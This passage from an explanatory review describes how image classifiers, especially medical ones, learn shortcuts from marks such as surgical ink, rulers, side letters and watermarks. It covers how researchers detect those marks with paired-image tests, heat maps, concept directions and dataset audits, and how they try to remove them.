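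A neutral patch is hard to find, because a brown one may look like pigment and a bright green one may be unlike anything in the training images. Using several different patches is therefore better than using one. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, compared their swapped side letters with randomly swapped patches of the same size.

Whether a mark changes a classifier's decision also depends on the threshold. Ink that raises a score from 0.05 to 0.45 changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5, so the scores are worth recording too. Adding a mark is also a different test from removing one. A classifier might recognise every tagged horse just as well without the tag, because the horse's own features are enough to identify it, and still classify a car as a horse when the tag is added.

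### Real ink, pasted rulers and generated edits

Marking the real object gives the most realistic test, because the mark does not look artificial, as with the ink in the Heidelberg mole photographs. But physical marking takes time and willing patients, and two photographs of the same mole always differ slightly.

Digitally pasting a mark into an image is easy and leaves every pixel outside the mark unchanged. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) describes a test in which researchers inserted black frames, ruler marks and red circles into 884 photographs of skin lesions. The frames imitate the dark border that some instruments leave, so they are not human-applied marks, but the test is the same. Adding a frame switched the prediction to "malignant" for 197 lesions, or 22.3%. The rate must have been higher among lesions that could switch, because the 884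 included malignant lesions, and any lesion the classifier already called malignant could not switch.

Testing only one example of a mark can give a misleading result. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) inserted 25 artefacts into each image: five frames, five rulers and five examples of each of three kinds of hair, with the rulers and hair cut from real photographs. Thin frames usually switched predictions from malignant to benign, while large frames did the opposite. Testing only a thin frame would have led to the wrong conclusion about large ones, and averaging over all five could have hidden both effects. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) ran a similar test with five types of frame, which switched almost all benign predictions to malignant. Rulers had a smaller effect.

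A pasted ruler may have sharper edges than a photographed one, or no shadow, and the classifier may respond to these traces instead of the ruler itself. Similarly, software that paints over ink can leave skin smoother than its surroundings. A sham edit helps to measure the effect of such traces. It involves pasting plain skin onto plain skin, or painting over an area that never had a mark, and counting how many of the classifier's decisions change. Very few should change if the editing itself has little effect.

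An image generator can blend a mark into the scene more naturally, but it may change other things. When Hinns and Martens told a generator to replace the water around a boat with grass, it also altered the faces of the people on board and added text on top of the grass. They noticed little distortion when the edited area was small and the generator had no instruction about what to paint, so erasing a corner watermark is one of the safer uses.

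Rahman and colleagues measured such side effects in their generator of skin images. At first, 78.5% to 84.8% of the generated images in their test had an average colour outside the range of nearly all real photographs. They traced this to the random noise the generator starts from, and correcting the noise reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. The controls for individual warning signs still interfered with each other. For example, turning up the control for regression, a sign that part of a lesion has faded, also increased the blue-whitish veil.

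They then checked the test by training classifiers to detect one known sign and seeing whether the edits would identify it. Their original design failed. For the veil, they had compared images with high and low veil scores, but almost no image had a visible veil, and the two groups differed far more in their blood vessels. After they matched the images so that the groups differed in little besides the chosen sign, the test identified the right sign for all 16 classifiers.

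As a negative control, they trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which contain nothing to learn about melanoma. Some of these also showed statistically significant responses to the edits. A significant change is therefore weak evidence unless it is clearly larger than the change in a classifier that cannot have learned the link. A similar control would be easy to run for ink, by training one classifier on images where ink always goes with melanoma and another on images where it is equally common on moles, then checking whether the paired-image test distinguishes them.

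Researchers who can't edit the images convincingly can still compare different images with and without the mark. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did this for chest drains, and needed only two data science students with no experience of medical imaging to label 300 X-rays with drains. The weakness of this method is that patients with a drain differ from patients without one in other ways, such as severity of illness.

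### Heat maps and the conservation rule

A paired-image test can only check a mark that someone already suspects. To find marks to test, DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to make COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones and the reverse. The generators often added or removed side letters and annotations, along with plausible changes to the lungs. This showed how the two groups of X-rays differed, but not which differences the classifiers used. The researchers therefore also examined heat maps, and they swapped the side letters to confirm that the classifiers relied on them.

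There are many ways to compute a heat map. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the horse classifier, divides the model's output among the pixels so that

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x),

where f(x) is the output for image x, such as the score for "horse", and Rₚ is the share of pixel p. This is the conservation rule. The method starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit j distributes its share Rⱼ among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

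Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j.

In a simple example, unit A contributes 6 and unit B contributes 4 to a "horse" score of 10. Three quarters of A's input came from the source tag and one quarter from the animal, and for B the proportions were reversed. The tag then receives 6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.25 = 5.5 and the animal receives 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.75 = 4.5, which add up to the original 10.

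The rule guarantees only that the shares add up. Giving every pixel the same share would satisfy it but explain nothing. A share of 5.5 also doesn't mean that erasing the tag would lower the score by 5.5, because a network's units can respond differently when part of their input is missing. A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not why they matter. Hinns and Martens gave each class of handwritten digit its own background colour and trained a network on the result. They point out that a heat map would probably have highlighted the background but could not have shown that its colour was what mattered.

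### Grouping thousands of heat maps

Nobody can study a heat map for every picture in a large collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts heat maps into groups so that a person has to look at only a few of each. It has four steps, followed by inspection:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of interest, for example all the horses.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size and shape. This makes them faster to compare and removes distracting detail.
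3. Cluster them with spectral clustering, which links heat maps that resemble each other and looks for sets with many links inside and few to the outside.
4. Look for gaps in the eigenvalues, a series of numbers computed from the links. If the heat maps fell into four completely separate groups, the four smallest eigenvalues would be zero. With real data they might be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, followed by a jump to 0.4, which again suggests four groups.

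The person then inspects the clusters and decides which show a legitimate way of recognising the object. Clustering the photographs themselves would not work as well, because photographs can look alike for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

The analysis found that the older PASCAL horse classifier used four strategies: it detected a horse and rider, a source tag in upright pictures, a source tag in wide pictures, or hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. Before running the analysis on the deep network, the researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 PASCAL classes by hand. They had missed the network's use of the blue padding around aeroplanes, which the clusters revealed.

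The tag produced two clusters, presumably because it ended up in different places once the upright and wide pictures had the same shape. This sensitivity to position is a weakness of the method. When Hinns and Martens placed handwritten digits in the four corners of an image, the clustering grouped the heat maps by corner rather than by digit. A watermark that moves around, or an ink stain, which has no fixed position, could likewise be scattered over several small clusters.

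### Do explanations reveal a mark that nobody suspects?

The horse example suggests that heat maps can expose an unknown shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on models whose shortcuts they had planted. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and gave one class in each a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the chosen class, and as clean if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class. They used this paired-image test as the standard for judging the explanations.

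One study tested three kinds of explanation. The first kind, produced by four of the methods, was heat maps. The second, TCAV, takes example pictures of a concept, such as a tag, and finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates them from random pictures. It then measures how the output responds to a small step in that direction. The third kind ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction.

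The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity scale on which identical pictures score 1. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, so the methods did find a known, visible tag. But maps from clean models also highlighted it, scoring 0.46 to 0.61. On dog pictures, the simplest method scored 0.76 for clean models and 0.71 for models that relied on the tag, so a highlighted tag was not evidence of reliance there.

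The researchers also examined maps for images without the tag, which may be the only images a user has if the tag is rare. A map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. For three of the four methods, the maps from the two kinds of hand model were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39). This showed that something had changed but did not identify a tag, and a user would rarely have a clean model for comparison.

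The conditions in this part of the study are stricter than those in the work of Lapuschkin and colleagues, where a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. If a mark is also common in the test images, someone who looks at enough heat maps has a fair chance of seeing it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of the participants learned beforehand that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The median ratings were:

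| What participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Relying model, no warning | Relying model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Even without a warning, heat maps and TCAV scores lowered its rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might well use a model with that rating.

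The study's practical advice is to use heat maps to confirm a suspicion, computing them on images that contain the suspected mark and for the class that goes with it. TCAV likewise requires the user to specify the mark as a concept and choose the right class. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it is not fully reliable even when the concept is known. In the matched test by Rahman and colleagues, it identified the right sign for 11 of the 16 classifiers.

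Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without it, then trained another program to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from. They tested the program on models it had not seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On one set of simple computer-drawn shapes, it was 98.7% to 100% accurate with heat maps. It was almost as accurate on images from unrelated classes without the planted mark, whose heat maps showed nothing obvious to a person. On another set of shapes, it was 72% to 83% accurate.

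They also criticised the similarity measure. In a test with artificial heat maps, an ideal map scored 1.000 and pure noise 0.965. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, two random images had a similarity close to zero, so the measure evidently behaves very differently on different kinds of images. The false alarms on dog pictures are therefore less certain than they appear. The ratings by the 200 participants do not depend on the measure.

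The reply does not provide a practical detector, though. The program learned from models with the same planted mark it later had to detect, so the mark was unknown only to people reading the heat maps. A hospital would need about 200 models for each possible mark, and anyone who can list the possible marks could instead run a paired-image test for each one.

### Adding up the evidence by named segment

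Clustering works poorly when a mark's position varies between pictures, but software can instead find the mark in each picture and average the heat map over it. *Global Saliency* (2019) applied this method to ink in 12,563 clinical photographs of skin. In the original collection, ink appeared on 48% of the moles and 58% of the melanomas. The researchers made a second training set with ink on 66% of every class, trained a model on each set, and compared how much weight the two models' heat maps gave to ink. The comparison is necessary because an average score of, say, 15 can't be interpreted on its own.

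Hinns and Martens extended this to many segments at once in their 2025 study. Software divides each picture into named parts, such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark", and computes

mean score of a segment = (sum of the heat-map scores of its pixels) / (number of its pixels).

Dividing each region's score by its number of pixels keeps a large area of grass from outranking a small watermark merely because it is larger. In one summary table, the watermark averaged 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. These tables revealed the watermark on zebras well before accuracy changed much, but they were less good at showing how heavily the network relied on it. As the share of marked zebras rose from 25% to the maximum, the watermark's average rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, even though by then the network ignored the animal.

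Their earlier method uses edits instead of heat-map scores. It changes one named segment at a time and records how often the predicted class changes. Removing the watermark changed the class in only 1.2% of all horse and zebra pictures, compared with 5.3% for trees, 4.6% for grass and 2.0% for fences. That is consistent with the 24.5% mentioned earlier for pictures with a detected watermark, since only about 5% of the pictures had one. A ranking based on all pictures can therefore put a rare mark at the bottom even if it strongly affects predictions for the pictures that contain it.

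Both methods found the watermark partly because the researchers had set the software to look for one. Their list of twelve segments for the zebras included "watermark" in place of "neck". A long list of possible marks is easy to write, but a mark missing from the list will not appear in the table.

### Finding the direction of a mark inside a network

A network represents an image internally as a long list of numbers, and a concept such as "watermark" often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, search for such directions without example pictures of any concept. The contribution of a single direction u to the output is

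R = (u · a) × (u · c),

where a is the list of internal numbers for an image and c describes how strongly the output responds to each of them. The contribution is zero if the concept is absent from the image, but also if the network represents the concept and does not use it. The method divides the space into a few groups of directions, called subspaces, that contribute strongly in different images. Each subspace then gets its own heat map.

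The researchers tried this on the "carton" class of VGG16, an ImageNet network. One of the four subspaces responded to the Chinese watermark. Its contribution distinguished cartons with the watermark from those without it with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best cluster from Spectral Relevance Analysis. The carton watermark is usually in the middle of the picture, which suits clustering, and the researchers expect a larger advantage over clustering for marks whose position varies. However, they knew about the watermark in advance, so the test does not show how easily someone who didn't would have recognised it in the heat maps.

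They also tested whether the watermark subspace affected the predictions. When they added Chinese watermarks to a quarter of the images of crates, envelopes, packets and safes, accuracy on these four classes and cartons fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the watermark subspace's excess contribution from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. This result is much better evidence of reliance than a heat map because it comes from an intervention.

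Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) argue in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that each concept needs two directions. The decoding direction detects where in the image the concept is present. The encoding direction is used to test whether the output changes when the network's activations are pushed along it. A good ink detector inside a melanoma classifier would thus show that the classifier registers ink, but not that it relies on it. Their method learns both directions without labelled concepts, and they used these directions to correct a faulty model in a toy example.

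The methods differ mainly in what the user has to know or have beforehand:

| Method | Needs | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-image test | A suspected mark and a convincing way to add or remove it | How many decisions the mark changes | Marks that nobody suspects |
| Comparison of different images | A record of which test images have the mark | Gaps in performance | Whether the mark caused the gap |
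| Single heat maps | Images that contain the mark | Where the important pixels are | Why they matter; may highlight unused marks |
| Spectral Relevance Analysis | Many heat maps and a person to inspect the clusters | Unsuspected marks in fairly constant positions | Marks that move around |
| Segment tables | A list of names that includes the mark | Rare marks in any position | Marks not on the list |
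| TCAV | Example pictures of the mark and access to the network's internal numbers | Whether the output responds to a known concept | Concepts nobody supplies |
| Relevant subspaces | Access to the network's internal numbers and a person to interpret the results | Separate strategies, including unsuspected marks | Marks mixed with other features in one subspace |

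## What can provenance records and dataset audits find before training?

Before training, a developer can examine only the images, their labels and any records that came with them. These can show which images have marks and whether the marks tend to appear with a particular label. They can't show that a model will rely on a mark, but the developer can use them to list possible shortcuts, which most tests on trained models need.

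### One X-ray from the clinic to a copied file

Data provenance is the record of where an image came from, who handled it and what they did to it. When taking a chest X-ray at the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of more than 220,000 X-ray examinations, a radiographer might place a lead letter beside the patient, and text on the image might describe the patient's position. The most useful records at this stage are the hospital, the department, the machine and the local routine for marking. At Mount Sinai, emergency X-rays had their own distinctive text. A developer who knew each X-ray's department could have compared the emergency X-rays with the others by eye, without training a network to tell them apart.

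The hospital stores the X-ray as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. Each file has a header with named fields for details such as the date and the machine. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026) defines one field, Burned In Annotation, as indicating only whether the image has enough burned-in text to identify the patient and the date. An X-ray with an arrow and the word "portable" could correctly have the value "NO", so an auditor can't use that value to rule out such marks. The field is also optional, and NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022) specifies that an image without it may or may not contain burned-in annotation.

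No one seems to have published a measurement of how often hospitals fill in this field correctly. EMBED, a public collection of 398,458 mammograms, gives reason for caution. It has a tag for images taken with a special compression device, but *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024) found that the tag missed many of them.

Before a hospital can publish an X-ray, someone has to remove the patient's details, including any in the pixels. Older programs black out fixed areas, chosen according to the machine's manufacturer and model, or discard the image. Newer programs use text recognition to find writing anywhere in the image. According to the *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023), they may also delete left and right labels, measurements and harmless clinical notes that are worth keeping. In one example from the *Medical Image De-Identification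 Benchmark Challenge* (2025), a program blacked out "SEMI-UPRIGHT" as if it identified the patient. In another, a program removed a patient's last name but left the first name.

Some programs are more selective. The one in *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) compares each piece of text with the patient data in the header and deletes it only if the similarity score is above 49%, so the word "portable" would normally stay. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) states that it can be hard to decide which text is identifying and that a human operator may have to intervene.

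Two hospitals that mark their X-rays in the same way can publish images with different marks after de-identification software blacks out text. The blacked-out boxes may also reveal which hospital an image came from. A log of the text the software found and the areas it overwrote, without the patient's details, would let later users count both the text marks and the boxes.

*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a second version of MIMIC-CXR, which contains the same images as JPEG files. These have no DICOM header, so anyone who wants a header field has to find it in the original version or a separate table. Users of the JPEG version must sign an agreement not to share the data. But in *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) reported finding a version of MIMIC-CXR on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload datasets,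 with no documentation or reference. A developer who trains on that copy gets the lead letters without any information about who placed them or what software did to the text.

### Datasheets, copies and merged collections

A datasheet is a document in which the makers of a dataset answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. The answers on collection and cleaning matter most for finding marks. They could state that one clinic inks lesions before photographing them, or that somebody cropped the rulers out of half the pictures.

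Datasheets are still uncommon for medical images, and users may not find the ones that exist. CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, received a datasheet some time after its release, but *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) points out that the dataset does not link to it. The paper proposes a "living review", an updatable catalogue that connects datasets with later work on them. It started with 16 datasets and 24 related items. A researcher who discovers pen marks in a collection could record them there, where later users might see the warning.

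Copies make it harder for such warnings to reach users. In May 2024, *Copycats* found 27 datasets related to the ISIC skin images on Hugging Face and 640 on Kaggle. The original ISIC datasets take up 38 gigabytes, while the versions on Kaggle take up 2.35 terabytes, about 62 times as much. Several popular versions, with around 13,000 downloads, did not state the original source or the licence. Some copies contain cropped images. Cropping can remove ink or a ruler near the edge, so a count of marks in the original may not hold for the copy. One supposed copy of PAD-UFES-20, a different skin image collection, contained images from ISIC.

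Both websites have forms for describing a dataset, but uploaders leave many fields empty. *Copycats* reports that uploaders most often fill in the fields for contents and collection, and usually leave out information about processing, cleaning and labelling. Kaggle also gives each dataset a usability score, but even datasets that scored 100% had problems. A description of provenance can be as vague as "uses internet sources". PhysioNet, which hosts MIMIC-CXR, has editors who check new submissions and can send them back if the expected information is missing.

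Merging collections can create a shortcut that neither of them had. Suppose one collection has 500 melanomas and 500 moles, with ink on 200 of each, and another has 100 melanomas and 900 moles, with no ink. Ink is unrelated to the diagnosis within each collection. In the merged collection, it appears on 200 of 600 melanomas (33%) and 200 of 1,400 moles (14%), and the odds of melanoma are three times as high for an inked lesion as for one without ink. This happens because all the inked images come from the first collection, where melanoma is more common. An auditor could find the problem if the dataset had a column recording each image's source, because the link between ink and melanoma disappears within each source.

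The COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues examined were an extreme case of this problem, because the training images for each class came from a separate source. ISIC 2019 combines several collections of skin images, so an auditor should count its marks by source as well as by diagnosis.

### How common are marks in real collections?

Several teams have counted marks by hand. Wegley and colleagues inspected all 25,331 training images in ISIC 2019 and found ink in 621 and rulers in 3,445 (13.6%). Annotators checked the images one by one and traced every ink mark in an image editor. They met regularly to agree on how to tell surgical ink from debris, and three independent reviewers then checked the results.

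The ruler count depended more on software. A neural network called ChimeraNet first located hairs and rulers, and people corrected its output where necessary. In an earlier test on HAM10000, the network classified 98.23% of pixels correctly. Most pixels in a skin photograph belong to neither a hair nor a ruler, so this percentage can be high even when a network locates hairs and rulers poorly. Its Jaccard index, the area of overlap between the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover, was 0.65. Neither figure shows how many rulers the network missed entirely.

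The paper does not break down the 621 inked images by diagnosis, which an audit for shortcuts needs. The released files should make this possible, because each ink mask (a black-and-white picture of where the ink is) has the name of the original ISIC image in its filename. An auditor could match those names to the public diagnoses and count the inked melanomas and moles. Rulers would take more work, because hairs and rulers share one type of mask and the filename doesn't show which of them an image contains.

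For pathology, Clusmann and colleagues looked through 3,795 slides of nine cancer types in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. On average, 11.6% had pen marks, but the share ranged from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. This range is itself a warning for anyone who trains a classifier to recognise the type of cancer. If a training set had equally many ovarian and prostate slides with these rates of marking, then

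P(prostate | pen mark) = 32.8/(32.8 + 0.9) ≈ 97%.

Public collections may also contain fewer marks than a hospital archive, since someone may have wiped or cropped the slides before uploading them. Clusmann and colleagues therefore asked five German pathology institutions to each check at least 100 randomly chosen cases from the past five years. The institutions found pen marks on 18.1% of slides and at least one marked slide in 30.1% of cases. Of the marked slides, 66.6% had readable text and 44.7% had outlined tissue, so at least 11% had both. A classifier trained on cleaned public slides could be given many more marked slides in such a hospital.

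In the mammography study, researchers labelled 22,012 EMBED images by hand and found circular skin markers on 22% of them and triangular ones on 5%. These markers are small stickers that typically show the position of a mole, a scar or a lump. After a first random batch, the researchers used a model to pick out more images that probably had markers, along with difficult images without them. This is an efficient way to train a detector, but it means the percentages do not apply to the whole collection.

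### From counts to a link with the diagnosis

With counts by diagnosis, an auditor can measure how strongly a mark goes with the label. The invented collection of 500 melanomas and 500 moles gives this table:

| | Melanoma | Benign mole |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 150 | 15 |
| No ink | 350 | 485 |

The factor of 13.9 by which ink multiplies the odds of melanoma is called the odds ratio, and an auditor can compute it directly from the table:

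(150 × 485) / (350 × 15) ≈ 13.9.

A value of 1 would mean no link. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 8 to 24, mainly because only 15 moles have ink. The calculation fails for very rare marks. If three melanomas and no moles have a certain stamp, the formula divides by zero, and the auditor can only report the counts.

A different measure makes the same ink look almost harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A classifier that saw nothing but the ink, and called every inked lesion a melanoma, would have a balanced accuracy of

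(30% + 97%) / 2 = 63.5%,

where 50% is chance. A developer might well decide that such a poor predictor is not worth worrying about.

The figure is low because the absence of ink in 835 images is only weak evidence about the diagnosis. Melanomas appear in 42% of those images, close to the 50% in the whole collection. Ink can still raise the score of a single lesion from 0.16 to 0.73. An average over all images obscures this effect, so an auditor should also report the share of melanomas among the marked images, which is 91% here.

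Mutual information, a measure that many automated audits use, has the same weakness. It is the average number of bits that a feature reveals about the label:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where A is the feature, Y is the label and H is the uncertainty in bits. In the table above, the label has an uncertainty of 1 bit before one looks at the ink and about 0.89 bits afterwards, so the mutual information is only 0.11 bits. An inked image reduces the uncertainty by 0.56 bits, an image without ink by just 0.02.

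### An automated audit of ISIC 2019

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, an automated audit that measures two conditions for a recorded attribute to act as a shortcut. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, adjusted for chance. Detectability is how well a network can infer the attribute from the image.

The audit can calculate utility from just a table of attributes and labels. To measure detectability, it divides the dataset into several parts, trains a network to predict the attribute using all but one of them, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true attributes.

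If ink is more common on melanomas, a network could guess "ink" just by recognising melanoma, and the ink would seem detectable even if it were invisible. For problems where the disease determines how the image looks, G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network for each label. One would look for ink only among melanomas and another only among moles, so recognising the disease would help neither.

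Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, with the diagnoses reduced to malignant and benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions were the most likely shortcuts. The software had resized and cropped every picture to the same dimensions before the test, so the networks could not use the original height directly. They must have used something correlated with it, such as the look of a particular camera or clinic. Age and skin colour were less likely shortcuts, since age has a fair amount of utility but is hard to detect, and skin colour is easier to detect but has no utility.

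A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so the researchers also estimated how much damage an attribute with a given utility could do. They added an artificial attribute that a network can always detect, such as a watermark in a fixed place, and trained classifiers on data that linked it to the diagnosis more or less strongly. They tested each classifier with the link intact and then with the watermark always on the wrong class. When the watermark's utility matched that of the year and the image dimensions, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the second test. This supports the point about weak predictors, since in a balanced collection a two-valued mark with a mutual information of 0.05 bits agrees with the label on only about 63% of images.

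The drop of 0.2 is an approximate upper limit, because a link is more likely to weaken or vanish at a new clinic than to reverse completely, and a real attribute may be harder to detect than a fixed watermark. The drop is still large enough to justify testing the trained model.

The seven attributes did not include ink or rulers. Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would automatically find shortcuts such as chest drains and X-ray watermarks, which other researchers had found by inspecting images. But it can test only recorded attributes, so a person or program must first note which images have a given mark. The ink masks of Wegley and colleagues could now provide this information for ISIC 2019, and a natural next step would be to rerun the audit with ink included.

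In tests that drew on hundreds of trained models, an earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts. An audit of this kind can therefore find faint artefacts, as long as the records show which images have them.

Rarity is a bigger problem, because utility is an average over all images. Suppose 2.5% of the images in a balanced collection have ink, and all of them show melanoma. Whenever ink is present, it indicates melanoma, but the mutual information is only about 0.025 bits. G-AUDIT's adjustments would change the exact figure, but a mark like this could still rank below the year of collection.

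The audit may also help indirectly. If images from a certain year or of a certain height are mostly malignant, a reviewer can inspect those first and may find that one clinic used both an unusual camera and a violet pen.

### How many images must a reviewer look at?

If a share p of the images have a mark, the chance that a random sample of n images includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

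If ink is as common as in ISIC 2019, a reviewer needs to look at about 120 images for a 95% chance of seeing any, which takes six minutes at three seconds per image. That sample would contain about three inked images on average, far too few to show a link with the diagnosis. To find 30, the reviewer would have to look at about 1,200 images.

Very rare marks are practically out of reach. Yang and colleagues showed that a network can learn from three marked images, and two of their datasets had 60,000 training images. Each of the three has a chance of n/60,000 of being in the sample, so the chance of missing all three is approximately

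(1 − n/60,000)³.

For this to be 5%, n must be about 37,900, or 63% of the dataset. Reviewing that many images would take almost 32 hours at the same speed, and the reviewer would still have to notice a single odd picture among tens of thousands.

Reviewers can miss a mark even when their sample is large enough to include it. The source tag in PASCAL VOC was on 15 to 20% of the horse pictures, so looking at 14 to 19 of them gave a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Many researchers must have seen the tag in the years before anyone reported it, but they probably didn't think a classifier could use it. In their study of chest drains, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues similarly noted that labelling part of a dataset by hand is slow, subjective and limited by the labeller's knowledge. A reviewer will do better with a list of possible marks and instructions to record every one, including those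 that look harmless.

An audit also needs far fewer pictures if the auditor knows which class to examine. About 7% of the Granny Smith pictures in ImageNet have a watermark, so a random sample of 42 pictures from that class has a 95% chance of including one of these. A random sample from the whole of ImageNet would need about 43,000 pictures for the same chance. But the researchers who found these watermarks knew where to look only because they had already found lettering by studying a trained classifier.

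### Letting software look for marks

A mark detector can scan the whole collection, but its usefulness depends on how rare the mark is. Suppose a detector finds 95% of inked images and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On ISIC 2019, it would find 590 of the 621 inked images and raise about 1,235 false alarms, so only a third of the flagged images would have ink. But a person could check all 1,825 flagged images in an hour and a half, instead of spending 21 hours on the whole dataset. The 31 missed images could still be a problem if they have something in common, such as a pale green pen that only one clinic uses.

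Someone has to label images to train such a detector. For the mammography detector, people labelled 22,012 images by hand, or 5.5% of EMBED. Such a detector will also find only the kinds of mark it was trained on.

Text recognition needs no special training for each collection, but it misses much of what people write on medical images. It works well on printed letters parallel to the image's edges. The MIDI report lists handwriting, very small letters and slanted text as difficult. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025) reports a score of 99.81% in the challenge where a program blacked out "SEMI-UPRIGHT", and attributes the remaining errors to burned-in text. The method used an existing text-recognition tool, which the paper says had particular trouble with faint or partly hidden letters and handwritten slide labels. The high score does not show that the tool handled text well,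 because it also covers all the header fields, and few images in the challenge had identifying text in the pixels.

These tools are therefore poorly suited to pathology slides. Two thirds of the marked slides in the German survey had text that a person could read, but much of it was presumably handwritten. Surgical ink, arrows, measuring crosses and the outlines around tissue contain no letters. Lead letters and rulers are physical objects that may lie at any angle. The MIDI report concludes that people still need to check the results, either for every image or for a sample.

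These programs look for text that identifies a patient, while an auditor needs to know about all text, especially the words that privacy software leaves in place. The same technology could help an audit if it listed every word it found, instead of deleting it, and counted how often each word occurred with each diagnosis. If "portable" appeared on 60% of the pneumonia X-rays and 10% of the others, the counts would show this before anyone trained a classifier.

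An image can meet privacy requirements by having no identifying text and still contain a ruler, an outline or a side letter. Reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD, for prediction models, and CONSORT, for clinical trials, encourage researchers to describe their methods openly in papers, and *Copycats* notes that researchers are adapting these guidelines for machine learning. Three G-AUDIT authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, but the paper presents the audit as a research method, not a requirement for approval. A developer could report marks in one table, with the number of marked and unmarked images for each diagnosis and source and a sentence on how someone counted them.

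## Does removing the marks, or retraining the model, solve the problem?

A developer who has found a mark can remove it from the images, change which training images have it, penalise the model for using it, or alter the trained model. Each approach has worked in at least one experiment. But most require the developer to know what the mark is, and a model that can no longer use one shortcut may rely more on another.

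### Removing the mark from the image

Cropping is the simplest method, and the cropped photographs in the Heidelberg ink study produced the fewest false alarms. But it works only for marks near the edge of the photograph, and it can remove skin that is useful for diagnosis. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (Maron, Hekler and colleagues, 2021) points out that sun damage and extra blood vessels around a lesion are associated with a higher risk of skin cancer.

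They tested a stricter method, segmentation, in which a network outlines the lesion and software removes everything outside the outline. They trained classifiers to separate melanomas from moles, using either HAM10000 or images from a 2017 ISIC competition, once with whole images and once with segmented ones. The balanced accuracies, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Training images | Test images | Whole | Segmented |
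|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Same collection | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| HAM10000 | Other sources | 57.6% | 69.9% |
| ISIC 2017 | Same collection | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| ISIC 2017 | Other sources | 77.6% | 78.2% |

Segmentation lowered accuracy on the classifier's own collection and raised it elsewhere, as one would expect if the backgrounds contained clues specific to each collection. But the one large gain came almost entirely from a Portuguese hospital's images, most of which have black corners. The HAM10000 classifier had a specificity of 30.9% on those images, and cropping off the corners raised it to 65.8%. The instrument causes these corners, so this result provides little evidence about ink. On images from two German clinics, segmentation lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 and 5.9 points, perhaps because the network outlined those lesions badly. Segmentation also leaves any ink or ruler that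 overlaps the lesion.

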